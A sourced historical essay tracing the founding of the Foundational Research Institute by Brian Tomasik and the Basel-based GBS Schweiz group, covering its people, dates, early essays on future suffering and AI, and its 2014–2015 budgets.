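# The origins of the Foundational Research Institute in GBS Schweiz and the Effective Altruism Foundation, 2013 to 2015

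## GBS Schweiz: how a secular association in Basel took up effective altruism

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small organisation that studied how to reduce suffering in the long-run future. It began in July 2013 and has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk since March 2020. It grew out of the work of the American essayist Brian Tomasik and a group of young people in Basel. The group ran GBS Schweiz, the Swiss chapter of a German humanist foundation, and had turned it towards effective altruism.

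Effective altruism is a philosophy and a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare charities by results per unit of money, many pledge a share of their income, and some choose a career on the same basis. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis 2022) describes how at least four communities came together between 2008 and 2012: the Singularity Institute with its discussion forum LessWrong; the charity evaluator GiveWell; Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians on which Tomasik was active; and two Oxford groups, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. In December 2011, according to Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*, people around the Oxford groups voted to call their umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism, and "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement. The name was barely two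 years old when the Basel group took up the idea.

### The German parent

The entrepreneur Herbert Steffen and the philosopher Michael Schmidt-Salomon founded the Giordano Bruno Foundation (Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, or gbs). They met in December 2003, decided two weeks later to set up a foundation, and had official recognition by 15 April 2004, according to the foundation's *Structure* page. They promoted evolutionary humanism, a worldview that bases its understanding of human beings on the natural sciences, rejects gods and miracles, and tries to build an ethics on that basis. The biologist Julian Huxley had argued for it in a 1961 essay, and Schmidt-Salomon restated it in a manifesto that the foundation commissioned and Alibri published in 2005. The foundation's *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment* gives the aim as a rational and evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions.

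Most of the foundation's campaigns were accordingly about churches. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Chronologie der wichtigsten Ereignisse* lists many protests against papal visits, state payments to the churches, religious discrimination by church employers and the circumcision of boys. In 2011, however, the foundation gave its 10,000-euro ethics prize to the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri, who had started the Great Ape Project, which demands a right to life, liberty and bodily integrity for great apes. The foundation then relaunched the project in Germany.

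Effective altruists trace much of their case for giving to Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", and animal advocates trace much of their case for animals to his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. A Swiss chapter that wanted to promote both causes could point to a philosopher whom its parent had already honoured. The German campaign relied heavily on kinship with humans. The foundation's booklet for the relaunch, for example, explained why chimpanzees and bonobos belong in the genus *Homo*. The Basel chapter would instead base its argument on the capacity to feel, which many more animals share.

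### Dating the chapter and its turn

The obvious sources don't give a founding date for GBS Schweiz. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which took over the chapter's work in 2015, describes it on its transparency page as a *Verein* (a member-run Swiss association) and a local chapter of the German gbs, but gives no founding year. The German chronology has no entry for it between 2011 and 2014. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's more detailed *Chronologie 2004–2017* covers the Denkfest, a freethinkers' festival in Zürich in September 2011, and lists the Swiss Freethinkers as hosts, with support from the German foundation and some unnamed partners. The lack of any mention of a Swiss chapter by name is weak evidence that it did not yet exist.

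The chapter certainly existed by the second half of 2013. Holly Morgan, a former executive director of Singer's charity The Life You Can Save, spent a weekend at a Swiss ski resort with about thirty effective altruists and described it in *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, published by the charity. She lists what her hosts had founded: Giving What We Can Switzerland, GBS Schweiz, the student group frei denken uni basel ("thinking freely"), three chapters of the student network THINK, FRI, and "this summer" a body to connect them all, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). Her report is undated, but she says the term "effective altruism" was coined less than two years earlier, which, counting from the vote of December 2011, means she wrote it by the end of 2013. Her list includes FRI, so it was written in July 2013 at the earliest.

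GBS Schweiz most likely took up effective altruism between mid-2012 and mid-2013. Anthis launched the THINK network with Mark Lee in June 2012, so its Swiss chapters cannot be older than that. When Adriano Mannino, the group's most visible member, left the Effective Altruism Foundation, its notice credited him with four years of building the movement in the German-speaking countries. The notice is also undated, but *Vegane Kaffeefahrt* (Bozic, 2016) still identifies him as the foundation's president in autumn 2016, so the four years began in late 2012 at the earliest.

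It is uncertain whether the association turned from secularism to effective altruism. Morgan credits one community with founding both the humanist chapter and the effective altruist groups, but she does not give the order, except for EACH. The chapter's parent organization and the name of the Basel student group both suggest that secularism came first, but the same few people may have held both interests from the start and found the German foundation's name a useful platform.

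### Who they were

In its notice, the Effective Altruism Foundation called Mannino, one of the two leading figures, a co-founder, a philosopher and "the main creative mind behind many of our activities". The author list of *Grundrechte für Primaten* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016) shows that by April 2016 he was also president of Sentience Politics, the group's animal-politics project. The paper, whose fourth author was Tobias Baumann, called for fundamental rights for primates in a canton's constitution. These are later titles, and neither source gives him an office in GBS Schweiz itself.

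Jonas Vollmer, who had studied medicine and economics and would later run the Center on Long-Term Risk, was first author of *Nachhaltige Ernährung*, a Sentience Politics position paper on food from April 2014 (Vollmer, Germann and Mannino, 2014). Patrick Germann, the second author, also signed for Sentience Politics. Prospective volunteers should ask "Jonas" where they could help, according to an autumn 2015 post in the *Working At EA Organizations series*. This was presumably Vollmer, which suggests that he handled much of the day-to-day organising.

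According to the same post, most of the group's employees had first volunteered for EAF or GBS. The pool of applicants was small, and the team already knew most of them. The leaders often did the paperwork themselves because reliable volunteers were hard to find.

### Two associations, one group

EACH was meant to be an umbrella organization, if Morgan understood her hosts correctly, but it soon became useful for tax reasons too. The Effective Altruism Foundation explains alongside its 2014 accounts that EACH obtained tax-deductible status somewhat earlier than GBS Schweiz, so some major early donors gave to EACH, the group hired some of its employees through it, and both associations ended up paying for the same projects. That year the two allocated 795,369 Swiss francs between them, of which 180,053 francs, a little under 23 percent, went through EACH. EACH carried 41 percent of the cost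 of movement building and operations but only 11 percent of the cost of Sentience Politics.

There is little sign that the two were otherwise separate. An announcement for an *Effective Altruism Meetup Switzerland* in March 2015 lists EACH as host at Efringerstrasse 25 in Basel, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* page gives the same address for EAF. This EACH closed in December 2015 and is a different organisation from today's EA Switzerland, which also uses the abbreviation. The current organisation formed from a merger of groups in Geneva and Zürich that started in 2015 and 2016, though the Geneva group shared some early history with EAF before separating from it.

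### Talks, votes and poker

In 2013 the group spent about 70 percent of its money on grants to other organisations and about 25 percent on Sentience Politics, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's figures. Individual donors supplied 93 percent of its income and membership fees 7 percent. In 2014 donors could say which international charity they wanted their gift to go to, and the board followed every such request.

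The student groups held events regularly and at little cost. During 2014 frei denken uni basel held 20 talks and meetups, the THINK chapter in Bern held 11, and the one in St. Gallen held 9. GBS Schweiz added six networking meetups, two three-day camps and about 70 blog posts. It also helped to organise that year's Denkfest, three years after the freethinkers' event in Zürich, so it evidently still had ties to the secular movement.

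Sentience Politics brought the group most of its publicity. Rice dates the project to 2013 and lists it under EAF, which did not yet exist; the spending figures confirm the year and show that EAF's predecessors funded it. According to Morgan's report for The Life You Can Save, the Swiss community's biggest success was a brief ban on meat in its university cafeteria, which led to 150 articles in national newspapers and a talk-show appearance. In spring 2014 Sentience Politics started its first popular initiative, to put plant-based dishes on the menus of Basel's public canteens. Under this Swiss procedure, citizens can force a public vote by collecting enough signatures. Voters eventually rejected the proposal, with more than 30 percent in favour according to Sentience's *Sustainable food* page, and similar proposals followed in Zürich, Lucerne and Bern.

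The position paper by Vollmer and colleagues, an example of how the group argued in public, covers climate, world poverty, security of supply and health before animal rights. Mannino was blunter among sympathisers. According to Bozic, who heard him speak at a vegan festival in Berlin in 2016, he said that a year of vegan eating saves 200 lives, while giving 100 dollars a month for a year saves more than 10,000. He added that converting every consumer is hopeless, whereas a law needs 51 percent of the vote and then binds everybody. Bozic, who thought Mannino no better than a man selling electric blankets to pensioners on a coach trip, reported these remarks to ridicule them, but they are a fair example of how effective altruists reason, estimating the result per unit of effort and then looking for leverage.

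GBS Schweiz set up Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in the summer of 2014 with professional poker players, who promised part of their winnings to the charities they judged most cost-effective. Rice dates the launch to June. According to the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* page, it took place in July at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, and around 50 professionals had joined within months. The organisers thought that good players have learned to maximise expected value, the average payoff of a decision over all its possible outcomes, and can apply the same habit to the effects of their donations.

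That page was part of a campaign for effective altruism, a joint project of the German foundation and its Swiss chapter. They argued for giving with Singer's example of the drowning child, saying that anyone who would ruin a 500-euro suit to pull a child from a pond should, to be consistent, give up 500 euros of luxuries to save one far away. The page mentions the REG launch as an event of the same year, so it dates from the second half of 2014, at least a year after the Swiss chapter took up effective altruism. The German foundation therefore seems to have got the idea from its chapter.

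### Sentient beings and the future

Some links between this community and research on future suffering are documented. Morgan listed FRI among the things the Swiss community had established, and the Effective Altruism Foundation reports that GBS Schweiz collaborated with FRI on research in 2014. The 2013 camp included a talk on wild animal suffering, meaning what animals in nature endure from hunger, disease and predators. Morgan remarked that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden cared more about animal activism than those in English-speaking countries. On the joint project's page, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung defined effective altruism as the attempt to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, whereas most definitions mention only "others".

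The rest is inference, though a natural one. A person who holds that the capacity to feel matters regardless of species has little reason to discount a being because it will live in a later century. If the same person ranks problems by the number of victims, as the group did when it pointed to some 60 billion animals slaughtered each year, the much larger populations of the distant future will come to look like the biggest problem. Concern for wild animal suffering is a plausible intermediate step, because it already asks people to care about harm on a vast scale that no human intends. The wider movement was also discussing the far future at the time. Nick Beckstead submitted his thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping it in May 2013, two months before FRI's founding.

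The joint project, however, recommended that donors support causes concerned with people and animals alive now: GiveWell, two deworming charities, bed nets, cash transfers and an evaluator of animal charities. Concern for all sentient beings also does not imply that preventing misery should come before creating happiness. That further premise defines suffering-focused ethics, and many effective altruists who think about the long run reject it. Mannino and his colleagues may well have held it already in 2013, since the Effective Altruism Foundation's notice on his departure mentions a "shared goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings". But the notice was written at least three years after FRI was founded, and the project page of 2014 still explained sentience as the ability to feel "happiness and pain, joy and suffering".

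## The founding of FRI in 2013: Brian Tomasik and the Swiss group

Brian Tomasik had put preventing suffering first since about 2006, and he has described when and why he switched to this view.

### From utilitarianism to reducing suffering

Tomasik, born in 1987, went to school in New York State. In late 2000 he heard the consumer advocate Ralph Nader speak at a local college and decided to work against suffering, as he told Robert Wiblin in *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (2012). In spring 2005 he looked up the word "utilitarian" and found that it described what he already believed. Peter Singer's writings then persuaded him that animals can consciously suffer.

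By then he regularly wrote philosophical essays, because an English teacher had set his class one every week. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose *Hedonistic Imperative* calls for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology. Pearce offered to get him a website, and the domain utilitarian-essays.com was registered on 12 June, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Pearce and a technician, James Evans, hosted it for free for years. At first, Tomasik published under the pen name Alan Dawrst.

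His views changed in the same year. In the site history on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he writes that until then he had been "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought it a moral priority to create new happiness, even in beings that did not yet exist. During 2006 he thought about how awful suffering is, read more of Pearce, and met a friend (whom he does not name) who believed that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. He came to agree that happiness does not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. His essays gradually came to reflect this view. In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and partly because the word "utilitarianism" put people off, whereas almost everyone favours reducing suffering.

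Tomasik wrote this account years later, but he showed the same preoccupation in an October 2008 interview, The Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering* (2008). He put the probability that insects can suffer at about 0.2 and the number of insects at 10^18. Even at a probability of one in a million, he argued, the expected number of suffering insects would be more than 100 times the number of humans. He also worried that physicists might one day create new universes in a laboratory. Infinitely many universes would almost surely contain infinite suffering. They would also contain infinite happiness, but he expected suffering to dominate because simple animals that die soon after birth are probably much more common than intelligent ones.

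That last argument is about quantities, so even a utilitarian who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could accept it. The conviction Tomasik had reached in 2006 is a judgment about value that does not depend on how many happy beings there are. He held both views, and both gave him reason to fear technologies that could multiply the number of sentient beings, a concern close to the subject FRI took up five years later.

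After earning a computer science degree at Swarthmore College, Tomasik worked at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013 on ranking results for its search engine, Bing. He took the job partly for the pay. In 2006 he had written an essay urging activists to consider well-paid jobs so that they could donate more, which the EA Forum entry on him calls the first explicit statement of what is now called earning to give. Microsoft matched donations up to 12,000 dollars a year, and he gave at least that much each year to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, two groups that promote vegetarian eating. He told Wiblin that he also kept savings in stocks in case he needed to fund projects outside any American charity.

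### Suffering-focused ethics

A broad range of views put preventing suffering before creating happiness, and most of them allow that other things matter too. Tomasik holds one of the stronger versions, that happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering. A weaker version might be only that helping a miserable person is more urgent than bringing a happy one into existence.

In *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, Lukas Gloor (2016) defended the stronger claim with a choice: die painlessly now, or undergo the worst possible torture for a week and then enjoy forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Anyone who refuses the second option seems to think that, at least in their own case, a great deal of happiness does not make up for a week of extreme suffering.

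Gloor concedes in the article, which the Center on Long-Term Risk still publishes, that some people would accept torture for a later reward. But they are deciding for themselves, and may be moved by a craving for the pleasure or a taste for adventure. So Gloor asks the reader to imagine a computer that can produce conscious experiences. It could spend a tenth of its capacity on the pain of walking barefoot over hot sand and the rest on the pleasure of swimming in the sea, with no memory or anticipation connecting the two. Many of us would cross hot sand for a swim, but it is much less obvious that we should run the program, since whatever feels the pain never gets the swim. This is a good reason not to base a rule for trades between different beings on the trades people make within their own lives. It does not prove that no amount of happiness could ever be enough, and a reader who thinks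 the right exchange rate is merely very high can accept everything in the example.

A standard objection is that such views recommend killing people, or even destroying the world, since the dead do not suffer. *Short Review on Part I*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that a duty to reduce suffering can exist alongside duties not to kill and to respect other people's autonomy. The philosophers Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld defend views of this kind. This answer works for people who accept those further duties, but anyone who judges acts only by their effects on welfare has to rely on practical reasons against violence. Tomasik shows some concern for the practical side in his history of the site, where he writes that naive utilitarianism can hurt society by making people more Machiavellian.

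### How Tomasik met the Basel group

The main accounts of FRI's origins do not explain how Tomasik and the Swiss group met, but they most likely met online. Tomasik was active for years on Felicifia, the utilitarian forum, and he told Wiblin that he had met about 200 of his Facebook friends purely through a shared interest in altruism. Tomasik's *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* also mentions a lot of discussion of the subject on Felicifia and in Facebook threads. None of this evidence identifies a specific conversation between him and a member of the Basel group.

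The most promising link between Mannino and Tomasik is their shared interest in wild animals. Mannino published two pieces in an Italian animal studies journal in 2012, one on nature, liberation and enhancement, and the other a debate about nature in an age of technology, according to the Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino*. In 2015 he wrote about humanitarian intervention in nature for the journal *Relations*, which also published an article by Tomasik on wild animal suffering that year. Few people were writing on the topic in 2012, so they could easily have found each other's work. Tomasik had also studied German for seven years, so language would have been less of an obstacle.

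Tomasik's interview with Wiblin, published in November 2012, may help show when he met the Swiss group. He talked about new organisations that excited him. He had advised the founders of Effective Animal Activism, which compared animal charities, and he planned to support Animal Ethics, a group that would draw attention to suffering in the wild. He mentioned neither a Swiss group nor an institute for research on the future, but eight months later he was looking for a name for such an institute. The plan for FRI may have taken shape in between, though in an interview about animal charities he may not have mentioned everything he was discussing with friends.

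### July to October 2013

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a Facebook poll to name a research institute on future suffering, and FRI was founded that month. The domain foundational-research.org was registered on 30 August, and in October Tomasik left Microsoft to concentrate on research. The Internet Archive first captured FRI's website on 21 April 2014. These dates come from Timelines, whose compiler, Issa Rice, took them from Tomasik's Facebook post, the domain register, an interview with him and the Internet Archive.

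The founding date is less well supported than the rest. Rice and the EA Forum entry on the institute both took it from FRI's own transparency page, so the many mentions of July 2013 come from a single statement by FRI. The poll does support the date. FRI still had no name on 11 July and was at most an agreed plan, so if it was founded in July, it was probably in the second half of the month. Seven weeks after the poll, the founders had settled on "Foundational Research Institute", or at least on the first two words.

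It is less clear what the founding consisted of. FRI had no expenses in 2013 because volunteers did all the work, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, though somebody presumably paid a few dollars privately for the domain. Tomasik still had a full-time job for the first three months. FRI in 2013 was therefore a name, a domain and some people who had agreed to do research together, and nothing indicates that it had its own legal form. The Effective Altruism Foundation's summary of its predecessors' spending that year does not mention FRI, as one would expect of a project with no expenses.

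### Who founded it

Tomasik is the only person whose own statements clearly make him a founder of FRI, and even he never claims to have founded it alone. He writes in his résumé that he "cofounded" the institute and "helped to create, organize, and advise" it, and on the front page of his personal site that he "helped to start" it in 2013. These could be the words of a main founder being modest or of one participant among several. His description of his role at Animal Charity Evaluators, the successor of Effective Animal Activism, suggests that he chose them with some care. He claims in the résumé only to have helped advise its founding, so "cofounded" evidently means a larger role than that. He also opened the poll on FRI's name, and he later raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee.

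The word "cofounded" implies at least one other founder. Tomasik names none on either page, and the people who seem likeliest have not clearly claimed the title:

| Person | What the person's own profile or published work shows |
|---|---|
| Adriano Mannino | Co-founded and led three non-profits, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety; the biography does not name them |
| Jonas Vollmer | "Ran" the Center on Long-Term Risk; no mention of founding it |
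| Lukas Gloor | Wrote the institute's 2016 case for suffering-focused ethics; no known statement about the founding |

Mannino's biography comes closest to a claim of having co-founded FRI. FRI worked on risks from artificial intelligence, and no other organisation in the Basel circle fits the label "AI safety" as well. But the biography, on the Parmenides Foundation's site, dates from long after these events, and the label could also refer to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which published a policy paper on AI in 2015 with Mannino as first author. Vollmer's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as Jonas V, describes a later job and doesn't mention founding FRI, but he could still have helped to found the institute before running it.

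The best evidence for Swiss founders is still Holly Morgan's list of what her hosts at the 2013 camp had set up. She wrote within months of FRI's founding, so her list is more reliable than most later summaries, but she did not mention Tomasik's part or name any individual founder. Her list fits well with Tomasik's "cofounded" if he and several people from the Basel group started the institute together.

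How the work was divided is unclear from Tomasik's titles. In February 2015 GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik* introduced him as the director of FRI and also as "our researcher". Later that year Tomasik (2015) signed *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* as a research consultant of FRI. A director and a consultant usually have very different responsibilities, so either his role changed during the year or the group used titles loosely. The phrase "our researcher" at least indicates that by early 2015 the people in Basel regarded FRI's work as part of their own.

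### A project of EAF, founded in Basel?

The Center on Long-Term Risk now states on its transparency page, updated in October 2026, that it "began as a project of the Swiss charity Effective Altruism Foundation". This cannot be literally true, because the foundation took over the activities and funds of GBS Schweiz in November 2015, 28 months after FRI began. Lower on the same page, the Center dates its founding to July 2013 and attributes its 2015 activities to GBS Schweiz and EACH.

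The shorthand is useful in practice because the institute was part of EAF until the end of 2021, and readers have to look there for its older accounts. It also makes some sense to treat EAF and its predecessors as one organisation, since the same people ran them. But the shorthand wrongly suggests that a Swiss charity decided to set up a research project and then staffed it. In 2013 there was no such charity, no staff and no budget, and the first documented step was when Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer, asked his Facebook friends for a name. Even for 2014, the Effective Altruism Foundation describes GBS Schweiz as doing research "in collaboration with" FRI, a phrase normally used for a separate partner.

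"Founded in Basel" is a better description, but the evidence does not fully support it either. The Swiss co-workers had their associations in Basel, and the city was an early home of the institute before it moved to Berlin and then London. However, nobody has documented a founding meeting there. Tomasik still worked for Microsoft that July, and the poll took place online. Basel is right if founding means giving the institute an institutional home, but the founders may have been on two continents when they agreed to start it. Statutes or minutes from 2013 could settle the question, but volunteers with no money to manage may never have written any.

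## FRI's first two working years, 2014 and 2015: research, staff and money

FRI spent its first money in 2014. GBS Schweiz, which until then had mainly funded other charities and animal campaigns, paid for research that year and published the results on FRI's website and a blog called Crucial Considerations.

Sources disagree about whose blog it was. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls it a project of GBS Schweiz, but Timelines lists it among FRI's blogs, and ignoranceprior's LessWrong wiki entry *Crucial Considerations*, last updated in June 2017, also attributes it to FRI. Either FRI took it over at some point or the people involved didn't think the distinction mattered. The domain dates from 30 November 2014, so unless the blog had an earlier address, nearly all of that year's research must have appeared on FRI's site.

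### What a crucial consideration is

The term "crucial consideration" comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It means an idea or argument that, if taken into account, would require someone to substantially change the direction or priorities of a plan for doing good. Bostrom (2014) gave an example in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference that July. A hiker with a map and a compass is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may be pointing anywhere, so the work of fine-tuning the route was worthless.

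Several crucial considerations can follow one another and point in opposite directions, which Bostrom called a deliberation ladder. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* gives an example about meat. A vegan comes across the argument that demand for meat increases the number of animals that get to live, and starts eating meat again. Later they decide that farm animals suffer more than they enjoy, and go back to being vegan. The next steps could concern farming's effects on wild animals, for instance through climate change. This was a practical matter for a group that campaigned for plant-based canteens. In a 2022 note on his essays about charities, Tomasik (2014) preferred better welfare on farms to lower meat consumption, because he could not tell whether eating less meat increases or reduces suffering in the wild.

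Bostrom thought that utilitarians meet such reversals unusually often, because billions of people have tried to lead good ordinary lives and learned from the results, but nobody has experience of influencing the next billion years. His rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity, but he allowed that someone who saw a big risk of "some hell scenario" might accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to make it less likely. This passing remark is close to the subject FRI had chosen a year earlier.

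If one overlooked argument can reverse the value of a whole programme, it makes sense to fund some research before funding the programme. In *Our Mission*, a later statement of FRI's aims, Gloor promised that the institute would stop its research and spend its remaining money on its recommendations once further study seemed unlikely to change them. But another overlooked argument could always remain, so it is hard to see when researchers could be confident that they had reached that point.

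### From wild animals to artificial intelligence

Three of FRI's earliest essays show how Tomasik moved from animals to artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote the first versions between 2011 and 2013, before FRI had any money, and kept editing them until at least 2016, so their present wording is only a rough guide to what FRI's readers saw in 2014. For example, the essay on arms races is dated December 2013 but discusses a book that Bostrom published in 2014.

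The oldest, Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), asked whether there would be more or less suffering if humans or their machines spread to other planets. Tomasik began by doubting that humane values would control the process. For that to happen, a single power would have to prevail over its competitors and keep its goals stable while repeatedly redesigning itself, and its designers would have to have cared about those values.

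Even people with good intentions might multiply suffering. They could make other planets habitable and stock them with wild animals, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. A powerful AI might also rely on what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, which are component programs whose learning process is close enough to pain to count as suffering. Life on a planet uses only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless it was extremely rare among them.

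Wild animals become less important in this essay. Tomasik thought that making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, but that human-level digital intelligence should arrive within a few hundred and wouldn't need habitable planets. Most of the victims he worried about would therefore live in computers. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 70 percent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't count happiness, so a reader who thinks happiness can make up for suffering could accept it and still want to colonise space.

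He also considered the possibility that crueller aliens would colonise the region if humans stayed at home. Suppose alien colonisation has a value of −1 and colonisation under humane values a value of −0.5. If there is an even chance that humane values lose control on Earth, and that outcome is as bad as alien colonisation, then colonisation from Earth has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. Staying at home has an expected value of −P, where P is the probability that the aliens come. Colonising is better only if P is above 0.75, and Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident. The numbers are illustrative, and he accepted that different numbers could reverse the result.

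He nevertheless advised against fighting space colonisation. He argued that the people who go on developing the technology will end up with most of the power, and that opponents have very little chance of stopping them. Opponents would do better to offer to accept colonisation in return for safeguards against suffering. A bibliographic entry for Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* dates the version on the institute's site to 9 April 2015. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* cites Tomasik's work from that year as an early example of research in the field.

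On 26 July 2013, fifteen days after the Facebook poll on FRI's name, Tomasik set out how such a deal might work. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical race between two movements to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like abilities whose owner could impose their own values on the whole future. Deep ecologists want to keep nature as it is, including the suffering. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

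Suppose they agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. The welfarists rate this outcome at 60. The ecologists care more about big animals and the variety of species than about the total number of animals, so they also rate it at about 60. Both sides do better than they would by racing, and neither takes any risk.

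The example works because the two sides do not want exactly opposite things and because each cares most about the first part of what it gets. Tomasik gave the counterexample of someone who values a brain by the square of its size. To that person, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so they would rather toss a coin for everything than split it. The more serious difficulty is enforcement. Contracts and courts enforce bargains in a market, but Tomasik admitted that AI development might have neither. He compared the final race to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. He hoped the sides could learn to trust each other during the many earlier steps.

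His idea drew on a 2008 proposal by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which he quoted, that charities for and against gun control should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they agree on. Ord later wrote an academic paper on the subject, *Moral Trade*, for the journal *Ethics*, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015). In *Moral Trade*, Paul gives up meat, though he doesn't think that animals matter morally, and in return Victoria, who cares mostly about animals, gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Two movements racing to build an AGI could not check on each other as easily as Paul and Victoria can.

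In the third essay, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) argued that powerful militaries would not leave advanced AI to private companies for long, so governments might well build it first. If those governments were hostile to one another, they would race, and a government afraid of losing would take risks with safety and be less willing to build a system that also serves the other side's people. Anything that makes countries less hostile, such as better treaties and inspections, more trade, or less nationalism, would therefore also make AI less dangerous.

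Tomasik did not think peace work was the best use of money. He suspected that technical research of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the former Singularity Institute, had a higher expected value, and he recommended peace work mainly to donors who did not want to fund such research. He also quoted evidence against his own case, the political scientist Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that arms agreements had never stopped the United States from developing a technology it really wanted. Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) shares this doubt, arguing that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and looking for other forms of governance.

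A friend warned Tomasik that writing about an arms race might help to start one. Tomasik thought the danger was small, because the idea was already in popular films and governments with decades of warning were more likely to negotiate than panic.

*Our Mission* helps explain why a group known for animal politics and advice on charities would pay for this. In it, Gloor uses factory farming as the model for what could go wrong. People's attitudes to animals are much better than when crowds watched them being tortured for fun, yet humans now harm far more animals. Technology made farming more efficient, and supply and demand expanded it without anyone having to be cruel. AI might lead to similar harm on a larger scale. Gloor adds that AI deserves particular attention because a superintelligent machine would be very good at preserving its own goals, so whoever influenced those goals might affect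 the future for thousands or even millions of years. The argument depends heavily on whether such lasting influence is possible. It gives a reason to study AI, but doesn't show which influence would reduce suffering.

Gloor wrote this after 2015, so it may make the group's thinking look tidier than it was at the time. Still, a GBS Schweiz profile described Tomasik as researching how to steer new technologies, particularly AI, in an ethically safer direction. The profile is undated but probably dates from November 2015 or earlier, because the association stopped its work that month. The post listed under it, from February 2015, was an interview about helping wild animals.

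### The director and the first employee

GBS Schweiz gave Tomasik the title of director, but the post was hardly full-time. Tomasik lists a second job in 2015 at FlyHomes, where he built a model to predict house prices in Seattle. In his essay on charities, he recommends FRI as an organisation he "co-founded and volunteer[s] for", so he may have been unpaid. However, he revised the essay until 2018, and the phrase could date from after 2015.

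In his résumé he reports raising FRI's 2015 budget and hiring its first full-time employee, but he does not state the amount or identify the donors or the employee. From early 2014 he ran free search advertisements for several organisations under Google's programme for charities. In September 2015 he concluded that none of them had gained a major donor or a promising employee that way, and he thought networking worked better because the best people know one another. If FRI was among those organisations, its money and its first employee probably came through personal contacts.

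Two researchers may have worked at FRI in 2014 or 2015, but the evidence for either is weak. Knutsson, a Swedish philosopher who had worked at GiveWell and chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, writes that he then became a researcher at FRI, but gives no date (Knutsson 2019). Kaj Sotala, who worked on how machines might learn human values, appears as an FRI researcher in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar 2016), a page on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an American funder of AI safety research.

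That page also lists a grant of 20,000 dollars, which the Future of Life Institute had announced in July 2015, and Timelines includes it in FRI's history. The money probably did not go to FRI. The institute's grant record, *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, places Sotala at Theiss Research in California. Sotala's paper on a related subject, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives Theiss Research and MIRI as affiliations and does not mention FRI. Sotala had evidently joined FRI by September 2016, but the grant is not evidence of FRI's income in 2015.

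### What FRI cost

FRI was a small part of the group, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's accounts for its two predecessors. The 2015 figures also include the foundation's own first weeks. All amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Project | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Research (2014) or FRI (2015) | 29,204 | 72,261 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 |
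| Movement building and operations (2014) or outreach (2015) | 110,894 | 131,413 |
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 728,067 |
| Total | 795,369 | 1,119,338 |

Research accounted for 3.7 percent of the group's spending in 2014, and FRI for 6.5 percent in 2015. These shares understate FRI's importance, because the group passed well over half of the total on to other charities. Research made up about 10 percent of what the group spent on its own work in 2014, and FRI about 18 percent in 2015. It was the smallest project in both years, but by 2015 it cost nearly as much as the poker players' fundraising scheme.

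The increase of about 43,000 francs would roughly cover one full-time employee on a modest salary, or a better-paid one for part of the year. The increase is approximate because the 2014 figures are donations allocated by the associations, while the 2015 figures are expenses, and "Research" may have included more than FRI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk puts the 2014 figure at 28,422 dollars. At that year's average rate of about 0.92 francs to the dollar, this is roughly 26,000 francs, some 3,000 less than GBS Schweiz's figure of 29,204 francs. The two need not match, because GBS Schweiz counted all its research, including whatever it spent on Crucial Considerations, while the Center counted only FRI's expenses. The Center's figure could also include costs paid outside Switzerland, in which case less of it would overlap with GBS Schweiz's figure.

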